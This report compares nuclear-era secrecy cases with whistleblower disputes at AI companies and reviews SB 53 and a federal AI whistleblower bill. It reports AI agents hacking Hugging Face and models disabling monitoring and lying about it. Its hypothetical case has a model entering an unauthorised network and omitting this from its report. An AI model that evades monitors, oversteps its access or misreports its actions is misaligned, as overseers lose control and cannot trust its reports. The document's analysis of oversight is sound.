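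The hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance. The board's majority said his conduct over the hydrogen bomb raised doubt about whether his future work for the government would be consistent with its security. The commission, whose chairman, Lewis Strauss, had long disliked Oppenheimer, upheld the result by four votes to one on 29 June 1954, a day before the clearance would have expired anyway. The commission's majority stressed that it relied on his character and associations rather than his opinions. Because Oppenheimer had in fact told a false story to security officers, the documents cannot show whether he would have kept his clearance had he supported the bomb.

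In December 2022, 55 years after J. Robert Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to revoke his clearance. She did so because the commission had broken its own rules, and she did not decide whether he should have kept the clearance. Like Judge Ali in the Zaid case, she addressed how the government had acted and left alone its power to judge trustworthiness.

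### Publishing from outside and inside

The 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive* tested whether someone without a clearance could expose the government's secrets to make a political point. Howard Morland, a former Air Force pilot, worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from published sources, interviews and factory tours. He wanted to show that secrecy kept citizens out of the debate on nuclear policy without keeping the design from other governments. In March, Judge Robert Warren barred the magazine from publishing Morland's article. He reasoned that wrongly blocking it would restrict the magazine's freedom of speech, while wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war.

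The government's case weakened as other people found the same information. Four cleared physicists at Argonne National Laboratory tried to correct the record by writing to Senator John Glenn about the government's own disclosures in the case. The Energy Department classified their letter, and they had to rely on student newspapers to publish it. In September a Wisconsin newspaper published a similar letter by a computer programmer, Charles Hansen, and the government dropped the suit the next day. In November the magazine printed Morland's article, which showed that a determined amateur could find the secret.

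James Doyle, a nuclear policy specialist who had worked at Los Alamos for about 17 years, wrote an article in his own time arguing that the United States should work towards eliminating nuclear weapons. Laboratory reviewers told him it contained nothing classified, and the journal *Survival* published it in early 2013. After a congressional staff member asked about the article, other officials decided it did contain classified information. The laboratory docked his pay, searched his home computer and restricted his access. It dismissed him in July 2014, citing budget cuts, but Doyle believed the reason was his views.

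His case is the closest to a modern AI engineer's. He had submitted his article for review, received approval and discussed only policy. This did not protect him when officials changed their minds, because an agency can classify information after its own reviewers have cleared it, and he could not publicly discuss the disputed passage. Even if the laboratory was telling the truth about its budget, it chose the timing badly, because other employees with unwelcome opinions would almost certainly notice the connection.

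### Sakharov in the Soviet Union

Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, first raised his objections inside the government. He calculated how many people radioactive fallout from atmospheric tests would eventually kill. In 1961 he passed Nikita Khrushchev a note opposing new tests, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of other officials for meddling in politics. The next year he tried and failed to stop a test he considered a needless duplicate. He supported the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere and thought his advice to a minister had helped bring it about, though the treaty also suited the Soviet and American governments.

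In 1968 Sakharov wrote an essay on nuclear war and intellectual freedom. It circulated in typed copies, and a Dutch newspaper and then *The New York Times* published it. The essay revealed no weapon secrets, but officials barred him from secret work. The government refused to let him collect the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. In 1980, after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, it exiled him without trial to the closed city of Gorky, where he stayed until Mikhail Gorbachev released him in December 1986.

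The first steps against Sakharov and Oppenheimer look similar, because both governments could take away a scientist's access without proving a crime. But Oppenheimer kept his post at a research institute in Princeton, gave lectures and had defenders in the press and in the Atomic Energy Commission. Sakharov could speak to the public only through foreign newspapers and broadcasts. An American agency's control over clearances matters less when the person it dismisses can still find a job, a publisher and a sympathetic member of Congress.

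### How far the comparison with AI holds

A cleared AI tester would be in a similar position to the nuclear scientists. Like Franck's committee, she might know of a danger that outsiders cannot see, and she would work under the kind of compartmentalization Szilard complained about in 1945. A rival state would also make her superiors reluctant to slow down. The Manhattan Project began because its scientists feared a German bomb, and nearly all of them stayed after that fear had gone. Fear of a Soviet bomb later led officials to override a committee's unanimous 1949 advice against developing the hydrogen bomb. An official who hears that a model is unsafe can always answer that China is testing a similar one, and the tester usually cannot see the intelligence that would support or undermine that answer.

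The argument about rivals can also support delay. Franck's group used it that way, warning that a surprise attack would start the arms race sooner. An AI tester could similarly argue that releasing an uncontrollable system would hurt her own country first. That would put her case in terms officials already care about, though this approach did not help Franck.

Nuclear physics and AI research both began in the open, but nuclear work became secret earlier in its development. In 1939 Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to withhold results about chain reactions. According to OSTI, the effort largely collapsed when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to cooperate. Within about two years, however, American and British scientists were keeping such work secret, and governments took it over before anyone had built a reactor or a bomb. AI developed in universities and private companies,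 and the companies had sold it to millions of people before the government classified any tests of it. Classification therefore covers less of AI. Nobody outside the Manhattan Project could argue on Szilard's behalf in July 1945, because nobody outside knew that the bomb existed. Independent researchers can study commercial AI models and publish evidence that loss of control is possible.

Private companies also develop AI, so the government is not the only employer. Rotblat could not have taken his skills to a rival bomb laboratory that shared his concerns, but an AI engineer who leaves a classified program may find work at another company or a research institute. Her new employer may impose its own confidentiality agreement, though, so she may still be unable to describe what she sees at work. A bomb program also needed uranium and huge factories that governments could control, whereas anyone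 with a copy of a trained model needs only computers to run it. Some disclosures about AI could therefore help a malicious reader sooner than the papers of 1945 would have.

Most of these scientists objected to a decision to build or use a weapon that worked as its designers intended. American whistleblower law would usually treat that as a policy disagreement, and the nuclear record mainly shows how officials respond to such disagreements. A tester who finds that an AI model evades its monitors is instead reporting a fault, and her superiors may not know about it. Arneson's answer to the petitioners, that the authorities had already settled the question, would not apply to a fault that nobody had considered.

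The Manhattan Project did face one fear of a catastrophic accident, that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Some of the project's physicists calculated the energy that such a reaction would release and lose, and concluded that it could not sustain itself. The worry never grew into a public dispute, partly because everyone accepted the same physics. AI researchers have no agreed calculation that could show a system will stay under control, so a similar worry in an AI program could divide the experts and let managers follow whichever ones they prefer.

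The petitioners also knew which decision they wanted to influence and that the president would make it, though they could not reach him in time. An accident in an AI program might happen without any presidential decision. A model could escape during a routine test a mid-level manager had approved, and an engineer who wanted to object might have only hours to do so before the test began.

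## Disclosure disputes at commercial AI companies

Most people who have publicly objected to AI development worked for private companies and held no government secrets. Their employers could not have them imprisoned for criticising a commercial model. Companies rely instead on confidentiality agreements, the shares that make up much of an AI researcher's pay, and their power to dismiss staff without giving a detailed reason.

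### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked him to sign an agreement never to disparage it. If he did not sign, he stood to lose shares worth nearly $2 million that he had already earned. He refused, which Sayidali and colleagues call a gamble, since the law offered him little protection.

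*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) notes that the agreement would have barred former employees indefinitely from criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts. For example, a signer could not safely have agreed with a newspaper article about a fault in ChatGPT. The agreement also reportedly forbade signers to reveal that it existed, so people deciding whether to join the company could not learn from them about the terms of leaving.

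Journalists exposed the terms in May 2024. OpenAI apologised within days, promised not to enforce them and told former employees they would keep their shares. Bullock and Arnold point out that the reversal did not change the law, so another AI company could still propose similar terms. A court might refuse to enforce them against a genuine whistleblower, but many people would keep quiet to avoid a lawsuit.

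### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the "Right to Warn"

The same month that Kokotajlo left, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said the company had earlier reprimanded him for sending board members a memo about its weak defences against foreign spies. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to the dismissal.

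In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Kokotajlo among them, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

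- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding pay that an employee has already earned
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may voice concerns to the public and to those bodies as long as they protect trade secrets
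- not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

A company would find the commitment on confidential information hardest to accept, because an employee could decide for herself that the other processes had failed. The signers tried to limit that problem by agreeing that staff should first use a company's anonymous process once an adequate one existed, which gave companies a reason to build one. The Espionage Act has no similar arrangement for cleared employees.

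### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

In late February 2026, as the government turned against Anthropic for keeping limits on military use of its models, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned on 7 March. She accepted that AI had a role in national security but wrote that the company should have deliberated longer over surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and over weapons that kill without human authorisation. Her main complaint was that OpenAI had announced the deal before defining its limits. The company replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

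Kalinowski could explain herself because she was discussing a contract that OpenAI had already announced, but colleagues who carry out the contract may not be able to do the same. As a safeguard, OpenAI said that its own cleared engineers would work with the government and that cleared safety and alignment researchers would stay involved. This does put people who understand the model close to where the military uses it. But a researcher who saw the model evade a limit on a classified network could not tell the public, and she might not be able to tell her own manager or the executives who could end the contract.

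OpenAI also said in March that the agreement did not cover intelligence agencies such as the NSA without a further change to the contract. If the agreement were extended to the NSA, OpenAI's cleared staff could lose their right to a jury trial if they faced reprisal for reporting concerns about that work.

### Public resignations and "Pacing the Frontier"

Two other researchers resigned publicly in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published a letter warning that the world was in peril. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and wrote in The New York Times that she objected to its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Both gave their reasons without disclosing technical secrets.

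In July, after OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked the company Hugging Face, employees tried acting collectively. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that over a thousand staff members at leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. With so many public signatures, an employer would struggle to single out one person for signing. The signers of Szilard's 1945 petition lacked that protection because only officials saw their names.

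Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September. He had read a report by Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) on the Hugging Face attack. METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems for signs that people could lose control of them. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Hindustan Times' reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes his public warning that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. The warning spread widely and drew lawmakers' attention. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea of pacing AI research.

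Coxon reported what researchers believed rather than a new test result, so his resignation is stronger evidence of alarm inside the companies than of any particular danger. Its timing probably explains much of its effect. METR had just published the facts about the attack, so readers could check that the problem was real without Coxon having to break a confidentiality agreement.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

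On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all worked on keeping AI systems' reasoning visible to people. Since late 2024 many AI models have written out their steps in a "chain of thought" before answering, which researchers can read for signs of intent to deceive. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper urging developers to preserve this ability. Its co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

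By the summer of 2026 staff at some companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In August Balesni and colleagues wrote a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

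Korbak had a separate reason to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI had agreed to let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack and made Korbak its technical contact, and METR hired Greenblatt to help read the records. Korbak says the two communicated through OpenAI's messaging system and the encrypted app Signal. Mia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, wanted to keep outside investigators away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little.

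On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", but the company began searching for the source of the leak. Security staff called the three researchers, among others, into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed the three in separate meetings held at the same time, and the three say they heard different reasons.

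| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels, which he took to mean METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She had repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once |

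OpenAI has kept its public account general. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company cited a breach of trust and violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself, which is hard to reconcile with the reason Wang says she heard.

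On 8 October the three published a letter asking OpenAI's safety leadership to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its own safety staff and outside ones. They also warned that such abrupt dismissals were frightening their former colleagues. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. An unnamed research leader had written in an internal memo the day before, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

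Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to look for the leaker, because a competitor could use details of a model's design. Disappearing messages made the search harder, since nobody can now check what the chats contained. Korbak replies that people across Silicon Valley treat such messages as a basic security precaution. All three deny leaking, and so does Greenblatt, who now works for METR. OpenAI has not publicly said what information the three allegedly mishandled or whether it identified The Information's source. It is also unclear whether OpenAI disciplined the other employees it questioned.

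In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni says part of him hopes the firings were simply the result of a badly run investigation by people who were paranoid and short of sleep. OpenAI claims a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details. It had faced a similar dispute in January, when it fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

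Even if every dismissal was justified, failing to explain them could do harm. Evaluators can read a company's records but often need staff to explain them, and employees who don't know which conversations got their colleagues fired may avoid evaluators altogether. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they now fear talking to outsiders. He wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, which OpenAI could do with little effort and without admitting fault. The subject is also serious. The Hans India reports that OpenAI has disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems while working on tasks, and that in one of them Astra reportedly lied to the user about it.

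### Espionage and tighter internal secrecy

AI companies also have to worry about spies. Free Press Journal reports that authorities arrested a Saudi national for allegedly bugging sensitive discussions in an OpenAI meeting room. The allegation is unproven, but it has already prompted calls for stricter controls. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers think companies need to limit more tightly which employees can access sensitive information.

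Companies had begun to do this before the arrest. In 2025 OpenAI started restricting some projects to staff specifically admitted to them, similar to the government's need-to-know rule. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems, but told its own employees not to discuss some subjects with them, including the design of its models, because the risk of leaks was too high. OpenAI announced a pilot that placed METR and Redwood researchers inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings that METR could share.

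These limits are sensible as protection against theft, since a stolen design would help a rival state as much as a rival company. But Balesni and Korbak's concern was also about model design. If a new design lets a model reason without leaving readable notes, an evaluator who may not discuss designs could learn that monitoring has become less reliable without learning why. A company could narrow this gap by letting a few named evaluators see designs under strict secrecy terms.

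The demand for phones shows that an investigation can extend into employees' private lives without a search warrant. An employee can refuse to unlock her phone, but she risks losing her job.

### What California's SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American law written for safety staff at the largest AI developers. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its whistleblower rules protect employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the advertising team who noticed a dangerous fault would probably have to rely on the state's older whistleblower law, which covers only reports of legal violations.

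A safety employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a fellow safety employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk".

Sayidali and colleagues criticise the catastrophe test's threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, as far narrower than the danger standard for federal employees. The definition expressly includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user. But it excludes lawful federal government activity, so an OpenAI employee who feared what the Pentagon might lawfully do with a model could hardly rely on it.

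Reports that a company has broken SB 53 are more useful in practice. The Act requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. An employee who saw her company skip a test it had promised in its framework could report that without estimating how many people might die as a result. The Act therefore gives a company's written safety promises some legal force, which internal policies usually lack.

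Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If a dismissed employee shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, as a federal agency must, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

Korbak and Balesni might count as safety employees, and what they told managers might be covered if they had reasonable cause to think the new designs met the catastrophe test. Their conversations with METR would not be covered, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company. OpenAI would also argue, as it already does publicly, that it acted on its information policies.

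Other laws offer only partial protection. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect staff at publicly traded companies who report investor fraud or violations of securities rules. New York law protects some reports of public danger. Federal immunity for confidential reports of trade secrets protects employees from lawsuits over the secret but not from dismissal.

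### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main federal proposal is the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business, whatever their job. They could report two kinds of problem:

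- an "AI violation", meaning a breach of federal law related to AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology

The bill protects reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. The worker only needs to reasonably believe that the problem is real. The bill could cover internal warnings like Aschenbrenner's memo to the board about weak security.

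Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not reach a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. A successful worker would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. An employer could not make her give up these rights by contract or force her into private arbitration before she sought relief. A company could no longer use an agreement like OpenAI's from 2024 to stop a former employee from warning Congress, but the bill would not invalidate the agreement's ban on public criticism.

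### Objections to the bill

Supporters have made most of the detailed criticisms. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object most strongly to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. A worker might have to show both that a danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could defend itself by pointing to any response at all.

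The reasonable-belief standard softens this objection, since the worker would not have to prove that the response was inadequate. But the wording could also leave a worker's first warning, often the most useful one, unprotected. If a researcher tells her manager about a serious fault on the day she finds it, the company could argue that her report doesn't qualify because nobody had yet had time to respond. Congress could fix this by deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues propose.

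They also want to protect outside evaluators such as METR's researchers. Because these researchers work for METR, the bill would not clearly protect them if an AI company punished them for reporting what they saw. They also propose that any punishment within 90 days of a protected report should count as a response to it unless the employer proves otherwise. If that rule had applied to OpenAI's three researchers, and Balesni's August proposal had qualified as a protected report, OpenAI would have had to produce evidence for dismissing him in October. That would be fair only if the rule also let a company keep genuine trade secrets out of the public record.

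The bill also does not explicitly name shares. Gitau and colleagues think it should, because courts disagree about whether an employee can recover shares she had not yet fully earned. For a senior researcher, those shares may be worth more than several years of salary.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether to protect workers who go public. Gitau and colleagues would protect them if reporting has failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. Bullock and Arnold defend the narrower list of recipients because of the risk to trade secrets. That risk is much smaller when a researcher says publicly that her company ignored a danger but gives no technical details, and Congress could protect such statements separately.

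### Classified information under the bill

The bill does not mention classified information. It protects only a "lawful act", so it would not cover an engineer who gave classified information to an official without clearance. The list of recipients includes "any Member of Congress", but secrecy rules would still govern what classified information she could share with a member outside the committees authorised to receive it, and the member's staff might have no clearances.

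The bill would still add some protection for an OpenAI engineer with a clearance who works on a Pentagon network. If OpenAI dismissed her for giving an unclassified summary to a member of Congress, or for reporting a classified fault to a supervisor with the right access, she could sue. But the bill would leave *Egan* in place, so it would help her little if the government withdrew her clearance first. It would not cover government employees, because it defines an employer by its involvement in commerce.

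### The bill's prospects after the midterm elections

Grassley's bill is before the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, whose chairman received a letter from 22 groups supporting the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons also offered nearly identical provisions as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

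In late September Grassley sought unanimous consent for the whistleblower bill, a procedure that passes a bill at once if no senator objects. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending, so the attempt had not succeeded. It is unclear whether a senator objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that a single objection, from Rand Paul, stopped another AI bill that month, a proposal by his fellow Republican John Kennedy to require an emergency shutdown mechanism in advanced models. Paul feared that an open-ended mandate would burden search engines and medical software. The whistleblower bill is less exposed to that criticism because it prohibits retaliation and does not regulate how companies build their products.

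The elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Bills that the old Congress has not passed by early January lapse, so sponsors would have to reintroduce this one. It has supporters in both parties, and incoming Democratic leaders have promised to scrutinise AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. But *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cautions that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

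Hearings may help company employees sooner than a new statute would. A committee can call a company's staff to testify in public about how the company handled an incident, and a witness without a clearance can answer most technical questions. She would still have little federal protection if her employer later dismissed her.

Congress could also change what California protects. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on safety rules for the most powerful models, would replace state safety laws, including California's, with a federal scheme. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a November revision by the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, would let more protective state laws stand. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the end of that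 month, so the bill's effect on SB 53 was still undecided.

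## One safety finding followed through five jobs

Two people with the same finding can be under very different rules, depending on who employs them. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator tests an AI model that maintains computer systems on its own. Its instructions confine it to one test network, but the logs show that it used a stored password to enter a second network and left this out of its report to her. Her managers plan to start using it on live systems in a week, without a person approving each change.

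Suppose the evaluator works as one of the following:

- a civilian at the NSA
- a scientist with a clearance at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses the government's public AI testing unit
- a contractor's scientist at an Energy Department laboratory
- an AI company employee with a clearance, working on a classified military contract
- an AI company employee in California with no clearance

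The logs are classified in the first four jobs, but in the California job they are only the company's confidential property. The table applies only if everyone she tells is allowed to receive the information.

| Job | Whom she can tell today | Does the finding qualify? | Time against the one-week deadline | Protection for job and clearance | Risk of calling a reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA civilian | A supervisor or any of three inspectors general | Probably, as an urgent concern, if the model is part of an intelligence activity | Three to four weeks to reach the intelligence committees | Internal complaints for both, with no court | Prison, dismissal and loss of clearance |
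| Commerce scientist | A supervisor, an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel | Yes, if harm is likely and near | Up to 45 days for the Special Counsel's first decision | Appeals board and courts for the job, inspector general for the clearance | Prison; if the logs were unclassified, the law might protect her job but not her clearance |
| Energy laboratory scientist | Her employer, an Energy Department official or a member of Congress | Yes, if harm is likely and near, including harm to co-workers | No deadline for dealing with the danger, but she may be able to refuse to take part | Administrative judge for the job, inspector general for the clearance | Prison, and no retaliation complaint under the department's rule |
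| Cleared company employee | A manager who handles misconduct, a Pentagon contract official, an inspector general or a member of Congress | Yes, if harm is likely and near | No deadline for dealing with the danger | Jury trial for the job, with large exceptions; inspector general for the clearance | Prison, dismissal and a lawsuit |
| Uncleared California employee | A manager, the state attorney general or a federal authority | Only if it threatens a catastrophe or the company broke the state's AI safety law | Up to 15 days for the company to report an incident | State courts; she has no clearance to lose | Dismissal and a lawsuit, with prison unlikely |

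In the middle three jobs, whether harm is likely and near depends on what the live systems do. The planned date makes the danger imminent. She could name a serious harm if the model would maintain the controls of a power supply, but her case would be much weaker if it would maintain payroll software.

### The one-week deadline

None of the five sets of rules guarantees a decision about the model within a week. At the NSA, a complaint under the 1998 Act would probably reach Congress too late. The agency's inspector general may also investigate the fault, but GAO, Congress's auditing office, reported that the inspector general aimed to finish investigations within 180 days. The inspector general's hotline may be quicker. According to the inspector general's office, hotline staff can pass an employee's complaint, with her consent, to the part of the agency able to deal with it.

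Inspectors general have one tool that might work in time. Federal law requires them to report a particularly serious or flagrant problem to the agency head immediately, and the head must send that report to Congress within seven days. Inspectors general have rarely used this tool. If one did, the report might still reach Congress on the day the model went live, and an inspector general cannot order an agency to stop a project.

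The person best placed to stop the plan is therefore the manager who made it, or that manager's superior. The law protects the NSA civilian, the Energy scientist and the California employee when they tell a superior. The Commerce scientist's protection is doubtful if she gives her supervisor classified details, though she would be protected if she gave them to an inspector general. If the company employee on the military contract reports to someone within her company, the U.S. Code protects her only if that person has the responsibility to "investigate, discover, or address misconduct", which a team leader who schedules tests might not have.

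If the NSA civilian resigned in protest, she could still file an urgent concern, because the U.S. Code's definition of an employee includes former staff if the complaint concerns the period when they worked there. This would not help her meet the deadline, but she would keep a lawful route to Congress after giving up her access.

### The Energy Department's contractor rule

Companies and universities run most of the Energy Department's laboratories under contract, so their scientists are not civil servants and the Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover them. Their main protection is Part 708 of the department's regulations, published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) as *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* (2019). Part 708 protects reports of a substantial and specific danger "to employees or to public health or safety", so a scientist could rely on it even if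 the model endangered only the people in her building.

The rule also lets her refuse to take part in dangerous work, which none of the other rules in the table clearly does. (The Commerce scientist may refuse an order to break a law or regulation, but this plan may break neither.) She may refuse if a reasonable person in her position would see a substantial risk of a serious accident or injury, or if she lacks the training or skills to take part safely. She must first have asked her employer to remove the danger, and the employer must have refused. Within 30 days of refusing to take part, she must also report the danger, with her reasons, to one of the people the rule names.

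She could do most of this within the week. On Monday she asks her managers to keep human approval for each change. If they say no on Wednesday, she can decline to configure the model's new permissions and report the matter the same day. These steps would protect her refusal, but her managers could still give the task to someone else. She would not be protected if the worst likely outcome were damaged software, because the rule requires a risk to people.

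Part 708 has two serious weaknesses. The deadlines in it concern her retaliation case, not the danger. If everyone took the full time allowed, she would wait about nine months for a first decision:

1. The department has 15 days to send the laboratory her complaint, and the laboratory has 15 days to answer.
2. The department has a further 25 days to pass the case to its Office of Hearings and Appeals.
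3. An investigator has 60 days to report.
4. An administrative judge has 90 days to hold a hearing and normally 60 more to decide.

Officials can extend these deadlines, and either side can appeal. The complaint also cannot be confidential, because the laboratory receives a copy with her name on it.

The other weakness is that she cannot file a complaint based on the same facts if she improperly disclosed classified or sensitive information while making her report. She could lose protection for an otherwise proper warning by sending one careless email to a congressional aide without a clearance. The provision discourages leaks, but it makes no exception for honest mistakes. It also leaves her less protected than someone in an unclassified laboratory who describes the same fault to the same aide.

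If she follows the rules, the judge can order reinstatement, back pay and legal costs, and may let her return to work while the laboratory appeals. The burden of proof is the same as under California's SB 53. If the laboratory disobeys, the department can refuse to pay some of its costs or end its contract, which is a powerful threat because the organisation exists to run one government site.

She could instead use the general law for civilian contractors, the U.S. Code's *Pilot program for enhancement of contractor protection from reprisal* (2025), which can lead to a jury trial, but she normally cannot pursue both remedies over the same facts. The contractor law excludes disclosures connected with intelligence agencies' work, while eCFR's text of Part 708 does not. For a scientist whose model test involves intelligence work, the department's own judge may be the better choice.

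### Keeping the job but losing the clearance

The Commerce scientist has the strongest job protection of the four cleared workers, but it does not cover her clearance. If her department demoted her and revoked her clearance over the same warning, she would have to take the demotion to the Office of Special Counsel and the revocation to an inspector general, under the rules in *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*.

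The split matters most if the finding is unclassified. She might then tell a reporter that the model had left its network and hidden that it had done so, and keep her job under the *MacLean* ruling if she revealed no trade secrets. She could still lose her clearance, because the presidential directive does not cover disclosures to the press. That would probably hurt her less than it would hurt the NSA civilian, because much of her institute's work is unclassified and the institute might find her another post.

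The cleared company employee may eventually take her case to a jury, and no employment agreement can waive that right. But the government controls access to the classified network. If a Pentagon official asks the company to remove her, the company is still liable for the reprisal. It may not be liable if the official has the authority to order her removal and leaves the company no choice. This exception is fair to a company that must obey its customer's security orders, but it means she could lose her place on the contract without either the company or the official answering to a jury.

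Despite its name, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 "does not grant protection for intelligence community employees", according to U.S. Space Command's *Classified Information*. It only creates the route to Congress, so the NSA civilian must rely on other rules for protection.

### Deception inside a test

The California employee faces an obstacle that the cleared workers don't. Under the state's definitions, as reproduced by FindLaw, a "critical safety incident" includes a model using deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count. The company may therefore have no incident to report if the evaluator was testing whether the model would lie about breaking its limits. It probably does have one if she found the deception by accident while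 measuring the model's maintenance skills, provided the deception also shows the higher risk.

The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Companies deliberately provoke bad behaviour in thousands of tests, and having to report every time they succeed might discourage them from testing. But the same deception could occur in either test, and the model's planned permissions would be equally dangerous in both cases.

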